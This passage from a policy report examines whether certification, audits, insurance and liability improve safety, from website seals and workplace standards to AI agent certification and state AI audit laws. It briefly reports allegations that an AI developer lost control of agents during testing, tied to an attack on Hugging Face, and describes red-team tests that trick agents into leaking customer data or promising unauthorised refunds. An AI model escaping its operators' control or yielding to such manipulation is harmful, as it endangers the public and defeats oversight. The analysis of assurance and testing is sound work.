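The membership also seems to have got worse. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of sites' earlier behaviour and used their later behaviour as a proxy, so the trend reflects changes in who belonged. Visitors may learn slowly, which would have let less scrupulous sites buy the seal and benefit from the good reputation its first members had given it.

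TRUSTe had little reason to turn companies away, since members paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied heavily on members' own assessments and on complaints from users. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change to a member's site.

BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result is weak evidence that stricter entry rules work. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and that difference could easily be chance. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate pointed in the opposite direction, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine was slow, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

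### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. It is a closer precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 than a website seal is, because both standards require a company to have certain procedures without setting the results it must achieve.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether companies certified to OHSAS 18001 were safer. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. With these data, they could examine separately whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification and whether injuries fell after certification.

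The answer to the second question appears favourable. BSI, which sells this kind of certification, describes the research as evidence that such management systems improve workers' health and safety. It says the research compared certified organisations with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industry. BSI has an interest in that conclusion, but the injury data did not come from BSI or any other certifier.

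A weakness of the data is that employers report the injuries. Certification might lead a company to keep better records, and so to report more injuries even as its workplace became safer. Managers might also discourage workers from reporting injuries for fear of losing the certificate. The Bureau keeps each employer's answers confidential, so a company has less reason to understate its injuries than it would in a public report.

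In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found that safety improved significantly after certification. They compared how 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets performed with how they would have been expected to perform. The safety gains were larger at companies with more complex operations. But sales growth, productivity and profitability improved too. Safer work might have caused some of that, or the companies might have sought certificates when new managers were improving everything.

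In a much smaller comparison of six Iranian companies, covering 66 company-years, however, injury rates were no lower in the years when companies were certified. Safety improved at only one of the three certified companies. Six companies are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume the standard works equally well everywhere.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

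Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic security controls, such as keeping software up to date and restricting who can use an account. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's computers. The government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

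In a 2024 speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister said that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. She said "we can now prove that it does" improve security. A later government press release repeated the figure and added, "proving it works".

The figure compares organisations that chose certification with organisations that did not, so it does not prove that certification makes organisations safer. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible. A company that volunteers for a security check when so few others do is probably more careful in other ways too.

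How much this matters depends on how likely the certified organisations were to claim before certification. If they had been as likely to claim as everyone else, certification would have cut their claims by the full 92%. If they had already been half as likely, the cut would have been 84%, and if they had been a fifth as likely, 60%. Certification would have had no effect only if they had already been about 12 times less likely to claim.

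A 12-fold difference is a lot for selection alone to explain, and some of the controls plainly work. For example, installing an update that removes a software fault stops attackers from using that fault. The scheme therefore probably prevents some attacks, but the insurance figure doesn't show how many.

An earlier official figure of 80% came from a somewhat fairer comparison. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), the comparison was between certified organisations and uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. This removes differences in what the insurance covers, but organisations that seek a certificate may still be more careful than others with the same policy.

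The insurance itself can also distort the comparison. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, notes that many certifiers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. A small firm that never asked for insurance may forget it has any and pay for the repairs itself. A firm that bought its own policy may have done so because it had already been hacked. If the two groups contain many such firms, certified companies will make fewer claims even if they are attacked just as often.

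The minister also said that organisations requiring their suppliers to have certificates have fewer incidents involving suppliers. But these organisations probably also vet their suppliers carefully in other ways, which could explain the difference.

In a survey reported in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, though this is their opinion rather than a record of what happened to them. 69% also said they had become more competitive since getting certified, which is a good reason to buy a certificate whether or not it prevents attacks.

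Insurers could give a better answer by comparing each organisation's claims before and after certification in records they already have. They could also look separately at suppliers that got certified only because a government contract required it. A fall in those suppliers' claims would be much better evidence that the controls worked than a fall among organisations that volunteered.

### New York's audits of hiring software

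Only one of these cases involves AI. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have each tool independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

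In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for evidence of compliance at 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other gives the software's scores less weight. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no need to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law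 did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the rule, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Plaintiffs can use a bad result as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may prefer to risk a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day. If so, the published audits would show better results than audits overall.

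*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53%.

Many of the audits were also unreliable. Some used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The missing data can change the result substantially. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio is 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of worst-case assumption and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

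Wright and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 with audits of the same tools in 2024, which might have shown whether employers were fixing biased software. Most audits did not identify the version of the tool, however, so a change in the numbers could have come from new software, different applicants or a different choice of data. They did find one definite change in behaviour, at an employer that used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Applicants for those jobs avoided any bias in the software, but they may have faced a biased recruiter instead.

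The city rarely checked the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

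Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's company, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

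### What the better schemes have in common

The table compares the schemes on four features that might explain their results.

| Scheme | Can outsiders measure the outcome? | Does anyone check the assessor? | Does failure cost the certificate? | Does the buyer read the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Yes, with automated tests | Little sign of it | Very rarely | No, visitors see a seal |
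| OHSAS 18001 | Yes, from injury records | Often, by an accreditation body | If the company leaves major failures uncorrected | Usually sees only the certificate |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly, from insurance claims | Yes, a body the government appoints | Yes, at yearly renewal, if controls are missing | Usually sees only the certificate |
| Local Law 144 | Partly, because data are missing | The city, but poorly | No, the law has no pass mark | Rarely, because applicants cannot find it |

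The best evidence of improvement comes from OHSAS 18001 and Gujarat. In both cases, someone measured the harm itself, and someone other than the client checked the assessors' work. Measurement was not enough in TRUSTe's case. SiteAdvisor's software could identify bad sites, but TRUSTe did not use it to decide which sites kept their seals.

Buyers did not read detailed reports in any of these schemes, so the cases are little evidence of what would happen if they did. Injuries appear to have fallen at workplaces whose customers saw only a certificate. Informed buyers may therefore matter less than competent checks on the assessor, at least where a failure also costs the company money. Workplace injuries cost an employer money through lost working time and higher insurance premiums, but a hiring tool's bias mostly harms the applicants it rejects.

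This pattern is suggestive at best. If five schemes had good or bad results at random, and each of four features was present or absent at random, at least one feature would match the results perfectly about one time in eight. The schemes also differ in ways the table leaves out, including their industries, fees and legal penalties. And the features may work only in combination.

### How to test certified AI directly

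None of these studies compares certified AI systems with uncertified ones. Gerchick and colleagues examined only audited tools, so they could not tell whether those tools were less biased than unaudited ones. The OHSAS 18001 results are an imperfect substitute for such evidence. American employers have long had to record serious injuries, but banks have no equivalent record of customers misled by their chatbots.

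Comparing incident rates would require a large study. If 5% of uncertified chatbots caused a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 chatbots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to hear about the incidents, and certified companies might be better at noticing and reporting them.

Putting the same difficult questions to every chatbot would be much cheaper. If uncertified chatbots fail 6% of the questions on average and certified ones fail 4%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between chatbots, about 65 chatbots in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to keep the questions secret and pose as ordinary customers.

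If a vendor has kept the version of its chatbot from before certification, researchers can put the same questions to that version and the current one and compare the answers. They could make the same comparison for uncertified vendors over the same period, which would show how much of any improvement came from better language models.

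## Insurance and legal liability as a price on unsafe deployment

Workplace accidents raise an employer's insurance premiums, so an employer can save money by preventing accidents even if no customer asks about safety. Insurance could give companies that deploy AI a similar incentive. A company that has to pay for the harm its chatbot causes will want insurance, and an insurer that expects fewer claims from careful companies can charge them less. Safety tests would help the insurer decide whom to charge less.

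Suppose, with invented figures, that a deployer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost its insurer $5m. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year, adds a 30% loading for its costs and profit, and charges a premium of $130,000. A safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident to 1% would halve the premium to $65,000. The deployer would therefore pay up to the $65,000 a year it saves for the safeguard.

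The safeguard is worth much more than that to society. If each accident does $50m of harm in total, including harm to people who never sue, the safeguard prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. The saving on the premium is 13% of that. If the safeguard cost $200,000 a year, its benefit to the public would exceed its cost, but the deployer would not buy it.

The incentive can be much weaker still:

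| Situation | Most the deployer would pay each year for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| The premium fully reflects the safeguard | $65,000 |
| Half of accidents never lead to a claim | $32,500 |
| The insurer cannot verify the safeguard and gives a 10% discount | $13,000 |
| Everyone pays the same premium, and the deployer pays the first $500,000 of a loss | $5,000 |
| Everyone pays the same premium, and the insurer pays the whole loss | $0 |
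| The deployer has no insurance but can pay $5m | $50,000 |
| The deployer has no insurance and only $1m | $10,000 |

Insurance can therefore make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A deployer that could afford a $5m loss would pay $50,000 for the safeguard if it were uninsured, but nothing if it were insured at a premium that never changed.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but serious AI accidents are still rare. If a safeguard halved a deployer's annual risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, an insurer would need a year of records from about 2,300 deployers with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time it had those records, most of the deployers would have replaced their models.

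### Who has to pay for the harm

Courts usually make a company pay for an accident only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. Strict liability can give companies a stronger incentive to be careful in a new field, where judges have little experience of what reasonable care involves. A court that has never heard of a safeguard is unlikely to find a deployer negligent for leaving it out. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to use AI less where even careful use does a lot of damage.

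People harmed by an AI will sue only if they notice the harm, trace it to the AI and think it worth suing over. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) mentions two cases. A judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110m because Google's AI search summaries allegedly defamed it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River claims that it lost $25m of sales in 2024 when customers read the false statement that a state attorney general had sued it. Insurers have little basis for pricing this risk, because a claim over a false AI statement can be as small as a discount or as large as $110m.

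### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

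AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page complaint that also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public about safety. The complaint's first legal claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

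Bonta refers to 80 known incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing in these cases, and nobody has independently confirmed them as cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

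The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these demands could cost far more.

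OpenAI could not pass much of this cost to an insurer, because California's insurance code prohibits insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases that the attorney general brings. If the state won, OpenAI would have to pay these itself, so the incentive wouldn't depend on an insurer pricing the risk correctly.

The case also tests liability for harm to outsiders. The attack took place during OpenAI's own tests, so customers who were happy with ChatGPT had little reason to stop paying for it. The accusation of misleading the public could affect the market for assurance. If it succeeded, developers would have more reason to get evidence for a safety claim before publishing it, though they could protect themselves by making fewer claims instead.

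Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. Its claims about ChatGPT include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A ruling on strict liability would help insurers estimate the cost of accidents that a careful company fails to prevent.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI. An insurer that sold a general liability policy in 2022 may have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes even though it never charged for the risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares this "silent AI" to "silent cyber", the unintended cover for computer attacks that insurers discovered in their older policies about a decade ago. Silent AI cover does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't thought about AI won't charge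 careful users less.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that Rosanes summarises in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC arranges AI insurance and would benefit if companies thought their existing policies were inadequate. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

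AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to aicentral. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made it easier for them to exclude generative AI from cover. One of its new forms lets an insurer exclude it from cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes it only from cover for advertising injury. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) says that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader.

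When an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the risk returns to the deployer. A large bank that can pay for its own accidents has a good reason to prevent them, perhaps a better one than it had under a policy that didn't mention AI. But a start-up with $1m in cash has little more to lose from a $50m accident than from a $1m one, and its victims may receive almost nothing.

Other insurers see AI coverage as a new business. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Munich Re covers both companies that build AI models and companies that use them. Armilla, a specialist, tests a client's models for weaknesses and checks how the client manages risk before it agrees to cover them. It refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. A refusal can be a stronger incentive than a high premium if customers will not buy from an uninsured vendor.

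Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25m of cover per organisation, backed by Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. Its policies can pay for losses from facts the AI invents, for an agent's wrong decisions and for some regulatory fines. Armilla also has a joint product with Chaucer, a cyber insurer that prefers to keep AI out of its own policies. Chaucer covers hacks and outages, while a separate Armilla policy covers losses the AI causes without a cyberattack (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026). Separating these losses should eventually give insurers clearer records of what AI accidents cost.

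### AIUC and its standard

AIUC tries to make up for the shortage of claims records by testing AI agents and giving the results to insurers. The San Francisco start-up launched in July 2025 with $15m from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some of them call for both a document describing a safeguard and evidence that it works.

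Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares the company to the independent organisations that crash-test cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). He and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, explained the idea more fully on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. Their favourite precedent is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped to set up in Philadelphia in 1752. It had to pay when an insured house burned down, so it set safety rules for buildings and sent inspectors to check them.

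A client first learns where its agent falls short of the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC then helps the client fix the problems, according to Schellman, the first accounting firm authorised to audit against the standard. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents. It might try to trick a customer-service agent into revealing another customer's data or promising a refund against company policy.

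Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes a detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). BSI advertises a similar audit in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The quarterly tests are an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 certification, for which auditors return only once a year.

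Three companies show the range of certified products. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first to get insurance backed by AIUC-1. It passed tests involving more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's press release *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, announced its certificate in May. Lovable, the coding platform that left Delve after the fraud accusations, followed in August, according to Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026).

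Kvist said that a new client's agent sometimes fails up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round, and that the failure rate often drops by 90% after the client adds safeguards, which would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%. If these figures are right, AIUC-1 improves products as well as assessing them, but AIUC has not published the data behind the figures.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The podcast's host cited research in which human testers got past every defence they attacked, including defences that stopped a fixed list of known attacks. A better measure would be the failure rate on new attacks by testers who had not helped the client.

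Insurance is meant to keep AIUC strict. Stan writes that the certifying body also underwrites the risk, but AIUC does not plan to pay claims itself. Dattani described a plan for AIUC to become a managing general agent, which designs and prices policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay the claims, and AIUC's income would depend partly on their profits. Mindgard identifies Beazley, a London insurer, as one of AIUC's partners.

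AIUC's founders say that insurers can use test results to estimate how often an agent will fail and how much each failure will cost, and that meeting more of the requirements would affect a company's premium. Neither they nor their insurers have published a price list, an example of a discount or a record of claims. ElevenLabs had to pass the tests to get its insurance, which is evidence that the tests affect who can buy a policy, but not that a better result makes the policy cheaper.

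Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is more sceptical in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits its own auditors, whereas ISO relies on outside accreditation bodies. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before 2008. Kvist answers that Moody's lost only its reputation when its ratings were wrong, while AIUC would lose money.

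Whether a share of the insurer's profit would discourage AIUC from certifying careless vendors depends on how large that share is relative to the certification fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $60,000 a year for certifying a vendor and 15% of the insurer's profit on the vendor's policy. It certifies a careless vendor with a 4% annual chance of a $5m loss, but the insurer sets the premium for a 2% chance. The insurer's average loss rises by $100,000 a year, which reduces AIUC's income from the profit share by $15,000. Refusing the certificate would cost AIUC the $60,000 fee. AIUC would need more than 60% of the profit for this incentive alone to outweigh the fee.

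Kvist argues that after large losses the insurers would stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business. That is a stronger deterrent, but it may take years to work. If AIUC had passed 100 equally careless vendors, the insurers would receive an average of four claims a year instead of two, and they could easily mistake the difference for bad luck.

The rules also have gaps. Mindgard, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI testing software, finds no published procedure for a client that fails a quarterly test. Kvist also said that much of the standard is about disclosure rather than fixed limits, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide what risk to accept, but this works only if they read the report.

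AIUC has also donated to AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of advanced AI. AIUC could sell more certificates and insurance if governments and companies followed AVERI's advice, though the donation does not mean that AIUC influences AVERI's research.

### What cyber insurers asked for

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses such as data breaches and ransomware attacks, is the closest precedent with a long record. For years, many cyber insurers did not know enough about their clients' security to reward it. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many of the insurers charged a flat rate or set the price mainly by a client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security controls, which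 they learned about from questionnaires.

As ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers raised premiums sharply, and many refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. This is a real safeguard, but insurers still relied heavily on what applicants told them.

A 2022 dispute showed the weakness of that method. Travelers, an American insurer, asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The risk of losing cover gives applicants a reason to answer truthfully, but Travelers found the discrepancy only after the attack.

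In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident. Multi-factor authentication, which insurers had made a condition of cover, made an incident only about 1.4 times less likely, and only when a company used it for all its important accounts and data.

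These figures have the same weakness as the British claims data on Cyber Essentials, because companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too. They still suggest that the questionnaires contained useful information but that insurers gave the most useful answers too little weight. Insurers needed many years of claims to learn this.

Some cyber insurers now scan clients' computers over the internet and warn them about weaknesses, so they no longer have to rely on a form. An AI insurer could similarly pose as a customer and ask a client's chatbot difficult questions every month. The insurer would find some faults before they led to a claim, and could lower the premium as soon as the client fixed them.

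### Losses too large for one insurer

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers like the one in the first example and collects $130m a year in premiums. It expects about 20 claims a year, costing $100m in total. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 35 claims in a year is less than 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose 400 of the deployers rent the same language model, and an update makes all 400 chatbots fail in the same week. The claims would come to $2bn, more than 15 years of premiums. Finding more clients does not help the insurer avoid this if they all use that model too. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, according to aicentral. Insurers worry more about a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

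Catastrophic risks are even harder to price. According to PYMNTS, AIUC's report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100bn in direct damage and trillions in wider economic costs. It would take 4,000 of Armilla's largest policies to cover the direct damage alone. A developer that went bankrupt after paying $10bn would have no financial reason to care about the other $90bn, so neither its premium nor its legal liability would reflect most of the danger.

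AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry worked together. Even then, a single catastrophe could cause losses many times larger than the available cover. Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would accept unlimited liability for an accident, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

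The act requires reactor operators to have insurance and caps their liability. Kvist puts the cap at about $15bn and says the government pays for anything above it, but the law leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond that. Much of the money below the cap would come from a shared fund, which every operator has to pay into after a serious accident at any reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of other operators' reactors.

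Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system for developers of advanced AI similar to the one for nuclear reactor operators. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and would have to buy insurance. If half a dozen developers also shared the losses, as reactor operators do, each would have a reason to ask how the others tested their models. However, a developer would gain nothing financially by preventing damage above the liability limit.

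*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) suggests making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a disaster that no company could pay for. If an accident did $10m of harm, and there was a one in 1,000 chance that the same fault would have done $100bn instead, the court could add $100m to the damages. This would give the developer and its insurer a reason to prevent such faults while the developer could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the one in 1,000 chance, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

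Compulsory insurance would also let insurers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because a developer could not legally release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurers would have a financial reason to judge carefully. But most have no staff who can test an advanced model, so they would have to rely on the same small group of assessors that developers use now.

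## Laws that require or reward outside audits

A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would create work for assessors indirectly. Lawmakers can also create that work directly by requiring audits, giving audited companies some protection in court, or restricting who may sell audits. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires audits, and California passed one that rewards them and another that restricts who can sell them.

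### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

The duty applies to developers that earned more than $500m in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own plan.

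The developer writes the plan, including the thresholds at which it will act. Suppose it promises to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. If it releases a model that scores 75%, the auditor can report compliance, even if most biologists would have set the threshold at 50%. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but the Illinois plans are public, so outside experts can at least criticise the threshold.

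Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and describe any redactions.

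Mandatory publication makes it harder to hide a bad report. But these terms still allow a developer to pay several auditors for private trial runs and then appoint the most lenient one.

A law that requires outside audits guarantees demand for auditors. This raises prices while auditors are scarce, and higher prices should attract new auditors. The requirement does less to improve the quality of audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

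The size of the fines also limits how much the law alone can make a developer spend. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. A developer that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than buy the kind of investigation that METR priced at more than $10m. It can also avoid both the fine and that expense by hiring a cheaper auditor.

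### California: some protection in court

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, tells a state agency to designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an assessor that a government has licensed or designated to verify AI systems. Developers and deployers don't have to hire one, but the law gives them an incentive to be audited. If a defendant in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI had an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

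According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 version offered far more, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

Developers would have bought more audits under the stronger protection, but perhaps worse ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $10m lawsuit. Without an audit, it would lose half of such cases, so it expects to pay $500,000 a year in damages. A quick audit costs $30,000 and a thorough one costs $200,000.

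| How the court treats audits | Audit | Chance of losing a case | Yearly saving in damages | Saving after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumes care if the developer has any certificate | Quick | 10% | $400,000 | $370,000 |
| Presumes care if the developer has any certificate | Thorough | 10% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Weighs the quality of the audit | Quick | 45% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Weighs the quality of the audit | Thorough | 20% | $300,000 | $100,000 |

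A developer is better off with a quick audit if every certificate gives the same legal protection, but a thorough audit is worth its price when the court weighs quality. The weaker clause in the final law could lead to fewer but better audits, provided judges and juries can distinguish thorough audits from quick ones. The clause itself may not help them much, because it mentions whether a company had an audit but not what the auditor found.

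A legal commentary on Mondaq says the clause's meaning is unclear but that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. The protection is also not yet available, because the agency hasn't settled the criteria. The law gave the agency until January 2028, but an executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027.

Connecticut is trying a similar approach. In its pilot, the state can approve up to five IVOs, and companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases (Kalkar et al.).

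### California: a register of auditors

AB 1405, signed the same day as SB 813, makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to sell or carry out certain AI audits without registering with the state. The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If a bank commissioned a red-team exercise for its own purposes, the testers would probably not have to register.

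Registered auditors cannot check their own work. For 12 months after leaving a company, an employee cannot audit anything there that he or she had a major part in. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars this only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can give a client a favourable report and then immediately ask it for a job.

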